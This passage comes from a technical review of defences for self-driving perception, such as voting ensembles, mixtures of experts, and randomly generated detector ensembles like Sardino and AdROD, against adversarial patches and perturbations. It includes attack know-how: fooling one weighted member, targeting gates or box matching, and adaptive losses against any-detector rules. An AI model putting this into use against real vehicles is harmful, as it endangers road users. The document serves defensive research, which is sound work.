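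The attack on the ensemble was therefore probably the weaker one. When the limit was raised from 0.03 to 0.05, EfficientNetB0 lost another four points when attacked alone, but the safety-weighted average stayed at 62.2%. A score that doesn't fall when the limit rises is one warning sign of a poor attack.

An attacker who knew the weights could also exploit them by fooling only EfficientNetB0. If that network gives a wrong class a probability of at least 0.88, the ensemble outputs that class even when the other two networks are certain of the right answer.

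### A vote that the attack barely touched

*A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (Khan, Chowdhury and Khan, 2022) combines a vote with two other defences. The system first reads any text on the sign with character-recognition software. If the text matches a known sign, the system uses that sign as the label. Otherwise, two networks vote on randomly cropped copies of the image, each enlarged to the original size. Inception-V3 classifies eight crops and ResNet-152 classifies ten, and the system chooses the most common of the 18 labels.

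They tested the system on 1,451 images of American signs in 18 classes. Under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.1, Inception-V3 alone kept 8% accuracy. Random cropping raised this to 58%, and the full system reached 87%. This gain is far larger than the one Gao and colleagues found, and the perturbation limit was more than three times theirs.

However, Khan and colleagues computed every attack on Inception-V3 alone. They call the attacks white-box, but for ResNet-152 they were transfer attacks. ResNet-152 casts ten of the 18 votes, so it can always outvote Inception-V3. This probably explains why doubling the limit to 0.2 brought Inception-V3 close to 0% but barely affected the full system.

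The random cropping is also less of an obstacle than it seems. Each crop for Inception-V3 keeps 280 of the image's 299 pixels in each direction, or 88% of its area, and there are only 400 possible positions. An attacker could use EOT to average the gradients over a sample of crops, add the gradients from ResNet-152, and attack the text reader as well. Khan and colleagues tested none of these steps, so the 87% figure is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

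It is also unclear how much the second network contributed, because it was not tested without the text reader. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, random cropping alone scored 89%, the same as the full system.

Both groups tested faint perturbations of the whole image. Neither attacked its ensemble with a sticker or patch.

### Combining detections

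Voting is harder in object detection because each detector outputs a list of boxes, and the system must first work out which boxes refer to the same object. In 2020, Casado-García and Heras proposed a procedure that pools all the boxes and groups those that have the same class and overlap enough. It then applies one of three rules. The affirmative rule keeps every group, the consensus rule keeps groups with boxes from at least half the detectors, and the unanimous rule keeps only groups with boxes from all of them.

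The choice of rule determines which attacks are easy. With three detectors, the attacker has to fool this many:

| Rule | To hide a real object | To create a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 3 | 1 |
| Consensus | 2 | 2 |
| Unanimous | 1 | 3 |

An affirmative rule is the best protection against a patch that hides a stop sign, but it lets anyone who can fool a single detector make the car brake for a sign that isn't there. Under a unanimous rule, fooling a single detector is enough to hide a real sign. Consensus is a compromise, though with only two detectors it requires just one vote, which makes it the same as the affirmative rule. A designer could use a different rule for each class, for example by accepting more false alarms for pedestrians than for speed limits, but the trade-off remains within each class.

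An attacker can also target the matching step. If the threshold for a match is an IoU of 0.5, two identical boxes stop matching once one of them shifts sideways by more than a third of its width. An attack that displaces the boxes, or changes the class in one detector, can therefore split a group, and the consensus rule can then discard the object even if all three detectors found it. Other methods, such as weighted boxes fusion, average the coordinates of overlapping boxes, weighted by confidence. This avoids discarding them, but a confident wrong box can pull the result away from the object.

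### How often is at least one detector right?

The quality of a combined detector depends on both its members and its voting rule, and a single mAP figure mixes the two. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two measures that do not depend on the rule. For an image *x*, let *O*(*x*) contain every real object and every false detection, and let *Eᵢ*(*x*) contain those that detector *i* gets wrong. Averaging over all images,

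$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \underset{x}{\text{mean}}\, \frac{\left|\bigcap_i E_i(x)\right|}{|O(x)|}, \qquad \text{certainty} = 1 - \underset{x}{\text{mean}}\, \frac{\left|\bigcup_i E_i(x)\right|}{|O(x)|}$$

Coverage is the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that all of them get right. If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle, and neither finds a dog, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. Older versions of these measures counted images instead of objects, and both would be zero here because neither detector found all three objects.

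Nagao and Machida collected 2,000 images from a camera on a simulated car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They began with the detector YOLOv8n and added RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD in turn:

| Measure | One detector | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.806 | 0.904 | 0.932 | 0.950 | 0.956 |
| Certainty | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.628 |
| mAP, affirmative rule | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.588 | 0.563 |
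| mAP, consensus rule | 0.522 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.609 | 0.559 |
| mAP, unanimous rule | 0.522 | 0.521 | 0.481 | 0.493 | 0.410 |

At least one of the five detectors was correct about 96% of the time, but no voting rule could take full advantage of this because none can identify which detector is correct. The best combination reached an mAP of 0.609, compared with 0.588 for RetinaNet alone, which is a small gain for running four detectors instead of one. Adding a fifth made the result worse under every rule.

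Detectors with different designs compensated better for each other's failures. FCOS and SSD had a coverage of 0.929, while YOLOv8n and the related YOLOv5n had 0.845. Running YOLOv8n on five cameras spaced 30 centimetres apart also raised coverage, from 0.806 to 0.903, but mAP fell from 0.522 to 0.387 even under the affirmative rule. The side cameras viewed the scene from slightly different positions, so their boxes often did not fit the objects in the centre camera's image.

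None of these tests involved an attack. High coverage on clean images doesn't show that an ensemble is robust, because an attacker can search for an input on which all the detectors fail. Coverage under attack would be more informative, because it would fall sharply if one patch defeated all the detectors.

### One patch against several detectors

An attacker can design such a patch directly. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, describe AdvAD, which optimises one patch *p* against several detectors:

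$$\min_p \sum_{m} \alpha_m L_m(x, p)$$

*Lₘ* combines detector *m*'s confidence in the objects with a classification loss and a penalty that keeps the patch smooth enough to print. The weights αₘ change during the optimisation so that no single detector dominates. AdvAD also rotates, rescales and recolours the training images, and blanks out random squares of the patch so that its effect doesn't depend on one small area.

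Zhu and colleagues placed a patch on each detected object in images from COCO, a general photograph collection. They measured the mAP of three detectors, including ones that they had not used to make the patch:

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
| AdvPatch, an older method, optimised on YOLOv5 | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| AdvAD on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
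| AdvAD on YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | 33.9 | 21.0 |
| AdvAD on Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2 | 28.3 | 29.0 |
| AdvAD on all three | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.7 |

The patch made for YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN cut SSD's mAP from 56.9 to 32.1, although the attack never used SSD. Adding SSD to the optimisation lowered SSD's mAP only to 30.7. Keeping one detector secret would therefore give a manufacturer little protection against this attack. YOLOv5 even scored lower against the patch made from Faster R-CNN and SSD than against the one made from YOLOv5 and SSD.

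The weighting contributed very little, since removing it raised each detector's mAP by at most 0.4 points. The older patch, made for YOLOv5 alone, also reduced the other two detectors' performance. Different detectors evidently share many weaknesses to patches, just as image classifiers share weaknesses to faint perturbations.

The evidence for an ensemble in a car is still indirect. Zhu and colleagues measured each detector separately and did not combine their outputs. An affirmative rule could recover many missed objects if the detectors missed different ones, but mAP doesn't show whether they did. The main results also come from photographs of everyday scenes. For driving, Zhu and colleagues show example images of patched trucks in CARLA and of printed patches on real vehicles, but give no success rates.

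### Mixtures of experts for road scenes

An ensemble combines its members by the same rule for every image. A mixture of experts adds a gate, a small network that looks at the input and decides how much weight each expert should get. If *wᵢ*(*x*) are the weights and *fᵢ*(*x*) the experts' outputs, the mixture and its gradient are

$$F(x) = \sum_i w_i(x) f_i(x), \qquad \nabla F(x) = \sum_i \left[ w_i(x) \nabla f_i(x) + f_i(x) \nabla w_i(x) \right]$$

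The gate might improve robustness by giving more weight to whichever expert handles an image better. But a white-box attacker can also target the gate itself, using the last term in the gradient. Suppose the gate gives a city expert a weight of 0.9 and a motorway expert 0.1, and they assign "pedestrian" to a pixel with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. The mixture's probability is 0.73. If an attack changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, the mixture's probability falls to 0.24, even if both experts' outputs stay the same.

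Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*, tested mixtures of experts on real driving images from A2D2, a dataset with 38 classes. They trained one expert on 6,132 city images and another on 6,132 motorway images. Their baseline was a single network of the same design trained on both sets. They ran all the tests on 2,842 images, half from each setting.

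They compared four gated designs. A simple gate gives each expert one weight for the whole image, while a classwise gate gives it a separate weight for each class, so the system can rely on one expert for lane markings and the other for pedestrians. Each gate was tested with and without an extra convolutional layer, which processes the combined output before the final decision. They also tested two ensembles without a gate, one averaging the experts' probabilities and one taking the higher probability for each class.

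The attacks changed each pixel value by up to 0.05. Besides FGSM and ten steps of PGD, there was a universal attack, a single pattern that the attacker computes once and adds to every image. This is closer to what someone could do to a moving car, because it doesn't require a new calculation for each frame. For networks based on DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation design, the mIoU scores (in per cent) were:

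| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Universal PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.4 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| City expert | 42.5 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Motorway expert | 20.5 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Ensemble, average | 34.2 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Ensemble, maximum | 40.8 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Mixture, simple gate | 42.9 | 7.8 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Mixture, simple gate and extra layer | 43.4 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
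| Mixture, classwise gate | 44.4 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Mixture, classwise gate and extra layer | 44.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

On clean images, all four mixtures beat the baseline, but a fixed average of the two experts did worse than the baseline. The motorway expert performs poorly on city scenes, and the gate is clearly useful there because, unlike a fixed average, it can give that expert less weight. The mixture with a classwise gate and an extra layer also did best under FGSM, scoring 13.0 compared with 8.3 for the baseline.

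Most of that advantage disappeared under PGD. After only ten steps, the same mixture scored an mIoU of 2.8% and the baseline 1.0%, and neither is of any use to a car. A program that labelled every pixel "road" would do about as well. If road covered half of every image, its IoU would be 50% for road and zero for the other 37 classes, which averages to an mIoU of 1.3%.

Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that mixtures are more robust in most cases, and emphasise the share of its clean score that each model loses under attack. That measure can mislead because it favours models with low clean scores. The motorway expert lost 67% of its score under FGSM, the smallest loss of any DeepLabv3+ model, but it also had the lowest score after the attack. A program that always outputs "road" would lose nothing. A car needs to find the edge of the road and the people on it, so the score under attack is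 what matters.

Under the universal attack, the mixture that did best against FGSM and PGD fell to 1.1, below the baseline's 3.6. Pavlitska and colleagues repeated the experiments with a second design, FRRN, and all eight mixtures scored lower than their baselines under this attack. The reason is unclear. The attack may work partly by misleading the gate, but the DeepLabv3+ ensembles had no gate and also did badly.

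With FRRN, the mixtures had almost no advantage over the baseline. The baseline scored 50.3 on clean images and 0.35 under PGD, and the most robust mixture scored 50.0 and 0.75. However, mixtures with an extra layer resisted universal patterns computed on other models better than mixtures without it, so the layer may help against an attacker who has no access to the system. The study has no baseline as large as both experts together, so the extra weights might account for part of any gain.

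### Experts inside a network

A designer can also place the experts inside a network rather than combining whole networks. In a sparse mixture, the gate selects only one or two experts for each image, so the network can have many more weights without much more computation. This would suit a car, where running several complete networks may take too long.

In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced individual convolutional layers or larger blocks in two ResNets with sets of experts, using CIFAR-100, which is not driving data. With ordinary training, the experts brought little or no improvement under PGD attacks. With adversarial training, replacing one block near the end of the network with a set of experts consistently raised accuracy under attack. Selecting two experts per image worked better than selecting one, but selecting more added little.

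The gate did not always choose experts well. One training method was meant to spread the images across the experts, but most images went to only a few. When the researchers bypassed the gate and sent every image to a single expert, some experts kept about 25% accuracy under attack, up to 7.5 points more than an ordinary ResNet-18 with adversarial training. They also beat the complete mixture they came from. The researchers suggest that these experts became robust because they received most of the adversarial training. The best result came from bypassing the gate, so it is weak evidence for choosing experts according to the input.

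### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement among the models might reveal that something is wrong, even if a vote cannot recover the right answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested this idea on stop signs. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on the same camera images and recorded the mean and standard deviation of the detectors' confidence that a stop sign was present, treating any confidence below 0.2 as zero.

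In most of their tests, a car in the CARLA simulator approached the sign at 30 mph. The detectors passed if their mean confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and then stayed above that level. The researchers ran 972 scenarios with different weather and obstructions, then 1,056 harsher ones that also included graffiti, adversarial patches from earlier research and signs with altered colours and textures.

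Disagreement between detectors was often a useful warning. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, the detectors' mean confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and then rose unevenly, with a wide spread between detectors. In a test with a real car moving at about 10 mph, a person stood in front of the sign. When the car was 10 metres away, mean confidence suddenly dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 and the spread widened sharply. A system that monitored the spread could have kept braking instead of treating the sign as gone.

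In other cases the detectors failed together. In one simulation, set in clear, bright weather, the car approached a sign with altered contrast, texture and colour. At 35 to 44 metres, mean confidence was about 0.65 and scores varied widely between detectors. At 31.55 metres, mean confidence had fallen to about 0.15, and the spread had narrowed because the detectors now gave similarly low scores. In a real test at 25 mph, again with a person partly blocking the sign, all five detectors missed it until the car was inside its stopping distance of about 19 metres. The spread was almost zero throughout.

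This weakness follows from the mathematics of the measure. If the confidences lie between 0 and 1 and have a mean of μ, their standard deviation σ cannot exceed

$$\sigma \le \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

The standard deviation can be at most 0.5 when the mean confidence is 0.5, and this limit shrinks to zero as the mean approaches zero. Confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.43 and would trigger an alarm. If an attack hides the sign completely, all five confidences are zero and so is their standard deviation, just as on a road with no sign. Vassilev and colleagues recognise this and treat low confidence combined with low disagreement as an indication of systemic failure. But they knew that a stop sign was there, and a car on the road would need a map or another sensor to establish that.

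A warning also doesn't show what caused the disagreement. Fog and low sun had the greatest effect of any weather in the simulations, so warnings would go off on many ordinary drives. The car would need a safe response, such as slowing down, and an attacker might set off warnings to trigger it.

A system that resists an attack still reads the sign correctly, whereas one that only warns of the attack must respond without a correct reading. The NIST tests measure neither ability against a determined attacker, because the researchers did not optimise any pattern against these five detectors. An adaptive attack would minimise all five detectors' confidences together, which would also remove the disagreement between them. *AdROD* (2026) also uses disagreement to indicate an attack, so it relies on first making attacks transfer less well between its detectors.

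## Does it help to change the models from frame to frame?

Attackers defeated most fixed ensembles by computing gradients through the members' weights. A dynamic ensemble hides those weights by generating new members from secret random numbers while the car drives. An attacker may know the method, the training data and even the program that generates the models, but not the models in use. Cipher designers likewise assume that the enemy knows everything except the key. But unlike a wrong key, an adversarial example made for the wrong network often still works.

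### From overnight retraining to new models in every frame

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, proposed making the models inside the car. The car makes twenty networks, each by adding random numbers to the weights of the factory's classifier and retraining the result, which is quicker than training from scratch. The networks vote on each image, and disagreement among them signals a possible attack. Retraining small classifiers of German traffic signs, which an electric car could do while charging, took 45 minutes on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an Nvidia computer small enough to install in a car.

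Attacks computed on the factory model fooled a newly trained sign classifier only 7% of the time, and at the best setting the vote defeated 98% of them. But the test was mild, because Song and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack at a setting that pushes the image only just across the factory model's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 they found larger perturbations transferred more often. They also computed every attack on the factory model alone, although an attacker who knew the method could retrain twenty networks and attack those.

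Song, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Sardino*, replaced the retraining with a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. It turns a list *z* of 256 random numbers into all the weights θ of a small sign classifier:

$$\theta = h(z), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Generating each classifier takes about 0.1 milliseconds on the same board, so the car can use a new ensemble for every frame. All 100,000 generated classifiers scored between 94.6% and 96.9% on ordinary signs, compared with 96.6% for a conventionally trained one. Sardino is not inherently robust in the strict sense, because its hypernetwork trains against a second network that learns to produce adversarial perturbations.

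Sardino's protection depends heavily on keeping its ensemble secret. An attacker who had the exact ensemble in use succeeded 52% of the time when the system raised false alarms on 1.1% of clean images. When the attacks came from a separately trained network, Sardino defeated 97.5% of Carlini–Wagner examples and 88.2% of adversarial patches, with false alarms on about 2% of images. These figures count any flagged attack as defeated because Song and colleagues assume that a person then labels the image correctly, but a driverless car has no one to do this. The patches were also weak, fooling even the network they were made for on only 33% of images.

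Changing the models every frame also means that nobody has tested the network that will read the next sign. Checking an ensemble of 100 generated classifiers on 4,410 images took 7.2 seconds, which is too long for a car to check each new ensemble if it generates one every frame. The car can at least store the random numbers used to generate the models, at 5.5 megabytes an hour, so that investigators can reconstruct them after a crash.

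### Does random choice help in principle?

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, give a theoretical reason to think that choosing between models at random might help. In their game, the defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks perturbations, with a small penalty for altering images. Against a known classifier, the best attack moves images just across the decision boundary. The defender would then do better by relabelling the strip where those images land, and the attacker would respond in turn. Pinot and colleagues prove that the game has no stable outcome if neither side randomises, and that for any single classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst case. The proof depends on the penalty. Without it, the attacker can push every image towards the boundary, and a stable outcome can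 exist.

They then trained an ensemble with a boosted form of adversarial training and picked one member at random for each image. The ensemble kept 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive version of PGD, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training.

The adaptive attack raised the members' average loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) proved in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that an attack on average loss can miss adversarial examples that exist. Suppose a system picks at random between two linear models of a two-pixel image, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a positive score means "stop sign". The image (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.4 on both. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, lowering each pixel by 0.35 raises the average cross-entropy loss the most. Both scores stay positive at 0.05, so the system would appear perfectly robust to PGD. But lowering only the first pixel by 0.5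 takes the first model's score to −0.1, and the system then misreads the sign half the time.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, adjusts the perturbation to fool each ensemble member in turn and keeps each change if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. Across five architectures, ARC reduced the accuracy of randomised pairs trained by Pinot and colleagues' method below that of a single adversarially trained network. The flaw in PGD can also inflate the scores of methods that train the members to have dissimilar gradients, such as GAL and TRS.

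In the toy example, a system that averaged the two scores would withstand every perturbation within the limit, because the average can fall by at most 0.35. Running several secret models and combining their outputs therefore avoids this weakness of choosing one model. But the attack still has to use a loss that matches the rule for combining the outputs.

Testing a randomised defence against only a few fixed patterns can also underestimate the attacker. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) describes a classifier that randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers attacked a small set of fixed resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over many more patterns because it "may not even converge". Athalye and colleagues found that the first attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. They bypassed the defence by using expectation over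 transformation (EOT) to optimise over the whole distribution of patterns.

### A dynamic ensemble for lidar

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection*, applied the idea to 3D detection. Their detector has more than five million weights, too many for a hypernetwork to generate reliably, so the hypernetwork generates only six of the convolutional layers and the rest stay unchanged. Four generated detectors process each lidar scan. The system groups boxes whose centres lie close together and discards any group that fewer than half the detectors support. Where a surviving box overlaps one from the original detector, the system uses the original's more precise box. This step raises average precision on clean scans from 73.3% to 83.0%, close to the original detector's 83.4%.

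They tested three attacks on 154 scans from KITTI, a public driving dataset. One hides a car by placing cardboard squares around it, one hides it by injecting false points with a laser, and one uses a laser to create a car that isn't there. The attack success rates were:

| Defence, and what the attacker has | Cardboard hiding | Laser hiding | Laser fake car |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 64.9% | 69.5% | 65.6% |
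| Fixed ensemble of four, its weights | 55.8% | 45.4% | 46.5% |
| Dynamic ensemble, the original detector | 5.2% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Dynamic ensemble, one old generated detector | 9.2% | 4.8% | 17.3% |
| Dynamic ensemble, the original and the hypernetwork | 14.3% | 6.7% | 24.2% |

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker knows more about the defense, as they should in a sound test. An attacker with the hypernetwork can generate an ensemble and attack that, but still does much worse than one who has the weights of a fixed ensemble. Much of this difference probably comes from the weights being secret, since the fixed ensemble's members differed in their mistakes about as much as the generated ones did. Adversarial training against the cardboard hiding attack did better on that attack, cutting its success rate to 7.1%, but the laser fake-car attack still succeeded 71.4% of the time.

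Xu and colleagues also built an on-demand version, in which a second hypernetwork generates an attack detector that activates the ensemble. In this version, knowing more did not always help the attacker. An attacker who had the original detector and the second hypernetwork hid a car with a laser 21.4% of the time, but one who also had the main hypernetwork succeeded only 10.4% of the time. Extra knowledge cannot weaken the best possible attack, because the attacker can ignore it. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to how hard it is to optimise against both hypernetworks at once. They sensibly rate the defence by the highest success rate across their cases.

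In outdoor tests with cardboard, the on-demand version recovered the hidden car in 5 of 7 successful attacks when the lidar was at a fixed point, 8 of 11 when it was at different positions, and 6 of 6 in recordings from another organisation's vehicle. These were transfer tests, because the attackers had planned the cardboard positions against the original detector.

### How often do the models need to change?

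A sticker or a piece of cardboard can't change between frames. Xu and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs at least several minutes to obtain the current models, plan an attack and set it up, so a new ensemble every minute or so would be enough if secrecy were the only goal.

Changing the ensemble every frame makes it harder for an attack to keep an object hidden, but easier for one to make a false object appear at least once. Suppose a patch hides a sign from a quarter of the ensembles a car might generate. If each car kept one ensemble for the whole drive, a quarter of cars would miss the sign throughout their approach. If each frame had an independent draw, the chance of missing the sign in ten consecutive frames would be about one in a million. But an attack that creates a false object may need to succeed only once. If it also fooled a quarter of the ensembles, its chance of succeeding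 within ten frames would rise from 25% to 94%. Real frames are not independent, since the same lighting and viewing angle can help an attack in many of them, but the effects would be in the same direction. A system that changes its models every frame should therefore wait for several detections before it brakes for a new object.

### How AdROD generates its detectors

*AdROD* extends the method to camera-based object detectors, with stop signs as its main test. A hypernetwork that generated every weight of its base detector, YOLO-small, would need 635 million weights of its own, and its training would be unstable. AdROD therefore generates only a small correction to each layer. If Θ is a layer's original weight matrix, with *b* rows and *a* columns, the new weights are

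$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

*B* has *b* rows and four columns, and *A* has four rows and *a* columns. For a layer of 256 by 512 weights, the hypernetwork outputs 3,072 numbers instead of 131,072. Over the whole detector, this cuts the hypernetwork to about 10 million weights.

Training minimises the average detection loss of *K* generated detectors, plus a penalty for similarity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{det},k} + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \gamma_n^2$$

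Here *N* is the number of layers that change, and γₙ is the average absolute correlation between two detectors' weights in layer *n*. All the detectors contain the same original weights, so the penalty favours corrections large enough to outweigh them. Raising β made attacks less successful up to a point but sharply reduced accuracy. Detectors with different weights may also still share weaknesses.

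AdROD therefore adds a second source of variety by scrambling the input. It divides the image into blocks of 4×4 pixels and rearranges the 16 pixels in each block, using a different order for each colour channel. The random numbers that generate a detector also determine the scrambling, so each detector learns to read images scrambled in its own way. A patch made for one scrambling looks different under another. All the training uses ordinary images, so AdROD comes closer than Sardino to inherent robustness, although the scrambling alters the input.

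The designers tested each part against SysAdv, the stop-sign attack that Wang, Luo and colleagues had built around braking distance and tracking. They computed the patch on the undefended detector and kept any object that at least one of ten generated detectors found:

| Version | Attack success | mAP@50 on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.8% | 56.2% |
| Varied weights only | 61.3% | 54.4% |
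| Pixel shuffling only | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| Both | 19.5% | 42.4% |

The combination is much stronger than either part, but it lowers mAP by nearly 14 points. Shuffling the pixels for an undefended detector that had not been trained on such input lowered mAP to 13.2% and raised attack success to 83.4%.

An attacker might weaken the shuffling defence by using a patch made of smooth, broad shapes. Shuffling the pixels in a block leaves its average colour unchanged, so such a patch should survive better than one with fine texture. The published results are consistent with this. AdROD cut the success of three ordinary stop-sign patches by about three-quarters, but cut that of a smooth version of SysAdv by only about three-fifths, from 37.5% to 15.3%. The comparison is not conclusive, because the smooth patch was weaker to start with.

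### Running all the time, or only when something vanishes

Keeping every detection from ten detectors produces many false alarms. The continuous mode, AdROD-I, reduces them by keeping a detection only if its confidence is at least 0.5 or it lies at one of the ten places in the image where the detectors disagree most. The theory is that a patch fools some detectors and not others, while all of them respond to ordinary false alarms in much the same way. AdROD-I then adds the original detector's results. This raises mAP@50 to 54.1%, with attack success still at 19.5%.

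The on-demand mode, AdROD-II, normally runs only the original detector and a tracker that predicts where each object will appear next. An object that drives away shrinks before it disappears, whereas a patched sign tends to vanish suddenly. If a tracked object vanishes without shrinking and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II generates detectors one at a time until it has recovered every missing object.

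On vehicle hardware, the two camera modes and the two lidar versions process this many frames per second:

| System | Undefended | Ensemble always on | On demand, no attack | On demand, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdROD, up to ten detectors, Jetson AGX Xavier | about 70 | 5.4 | 68.7 | 13.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, four detectors, Jetson AGX Orin | 12.5 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 3.8 |

Generating the models takes little of this time. In AdROD, producing a detector's weights takes about a sixth as long as running the original detector once. The dynamic lidar ensemble takes only 7% longer than a fixed ensemble of the same size. The added time comes mainly from running several networks on every frame, which any ensemble has to do.

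AdROD-II's average of 13.9 frames per second meets a commonly used deadline of 100 milliseconds per frame, but it needs to meet that deadline on every frame. If it has to run all ten detectors, its published timings imply about 5.4 frames per second, no faster than the continuous mode. That would happen when a patch fools most of the detectors, which is when the car most needs fast detection. At that rate, a car moving at 50 km/h travels about 2.6 metres between frames.

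Lidar scanners typically produce ten scans a second. Xu and colleagues project that their on-demand version would process 15.2 scans a second on two Orin boards when there is no attack. The same calculation gives 7.6 under attack, which is too slow to keep up. Some of the same researchers have since tried an approach that needs less computation. In *Depth Priors-informed Purification Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) filter the lidar points before detection and report protection comparable to leading neural-network defences.

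### Stop signs on real and simulated roads

AdROD's designers printed a SysAdv patch, fixed it to a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. Against the undefended detector, the attack succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. Its average success rate over the whole approach was 2.5% against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. These averages include the first eight metres, where the patch had no effect even on the undefended detector, but AdROD still protected the detector well at close range. A detector adversarially trained on stop-sign patches did about as well and needed no extra computation at run time.

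A test with another organisation's vehicle was harder. Its wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller, and the car drove at 20 km/h while recording ten frames a second. A patch optimised at high resolution succeeded in 75.9% of frames without a defence, 31.0% with AdROD-I and 34.5% with AdROD-II. For a low-resolution patch, the figures were 71.9%, 21.9% and 34.4%. These percentages are consistent with totals of 29 and 32 frames, or about three seconds of driving per patch. If so, one frame changes a result by more than three points, and the differences between AdROD-I and AdROD-II mean little. The rise in attack success from the first outdoor test is too large to be explained by the small number of frames.

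A car can miss the sign in a third of the frames and still stop for it. In a simulation in OpenCDA, a driving system connected to the CARLA simulator, the car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short window, two of them consecutive. With either mode of AdROD, it missed no stops at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the car still missed none with AdROD-I but occasionally missed one with AdROD-II, because it passed the sign before the tracker had enough frames to detect that the sign had vanished. The undefended car's performance fell rapidly as speed increased. At 40 km/h, it missed more than half its stops even when the designers partly matched the patch's brightness to its surroundings, which weakens the attack.

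The simulated perception system normally ran 20 times a second, far faster than AdROD-I runs on the Xavier. The designers also tried slower rates, and AdROD-I missed no stops at 40 km/h even at five frames a second. AdROD-II missed more stops at five to ten frames a second. These tests used SysAdv patches, which were not optimised against AdROD, so they show how the defence performs against an attacker who has not prepared for it.

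AdROD's advantage over adversarial training is that it works against a wider range of attacks. In tests with digitally added patches, the detector trained on stop-sign patches did better than AdROD-I against all four stop-sign attacks, though by less than one point against SysAdv. But attacks on cars succeeded against that detector 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 25% to 29% for AdROD-I.

### What the adaptive tests leave open

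The designers also attacked AdROD with knowledge of how it works. The attacker optimised a patch to hide a stop sign from the original detector and from two or ten surrogates, which are detectors that the attacker obtains or generates as stand-ins for the secret ones. The designers then tested each patch on the undefended detector and on AdROD-I:

| What the attacker has | Undefended, two surrogates | Undefended, ten | AdROD-I, two surrogates | AdROD-I, ten |
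|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector and old generated weights | 62.5% | 32.6% | 24.1% | 18.4% |
| Original detector and hypernetwork | 62.1% | 22.2% | 25.7% | 15.3% |
| All of these | 62.8% | 23.4% | 24.5% | 16.9% |

An attacker who used only the original detector, with no surrogates, succeeded 72.8% of the time against the undefended detector and 19.5% of the time against AdROD-I. The best adaptive attack raised success against AdROD-I by only about six points, to 25.7%. Using ten surrogates made the attack weaker against both targets. The designers attribute this to the greater difficulty of making one patch hide the sign from more detectors at once. If they are right, the generated detectors differ so much that a patch that fools some of them fails on others, and the defence works as intended.

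The optimisation may instead have stopped before it found a good patch. This is an inference from the table, since *AdROD* gives no step counts or loss curves for these attacks. All three attacks with ten surrogates did worse against AdROD-I than the plain patch did. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the plain patch, so the true worst case cannot be below 19.5%. Ten surrogates should also represent the range of possible detectors better than two, so a patch that worked on them should transfer better to new ones. The drop on the undefended detector is weaker evidence, because if every detector counts equally in the loss, going from two surrogates to ten cuts the original detector's share from a third to an eleventh, and fooling it matters less to the optimisation.

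The attack may also have used the wrong loss. AdROD-I keeps the sign if even one detector finds it with enough confidence, so the attacker has to lower the highest confidence among the ten. An attacker who optimizes an average loss can waste effort on detectors that the patch already fools.

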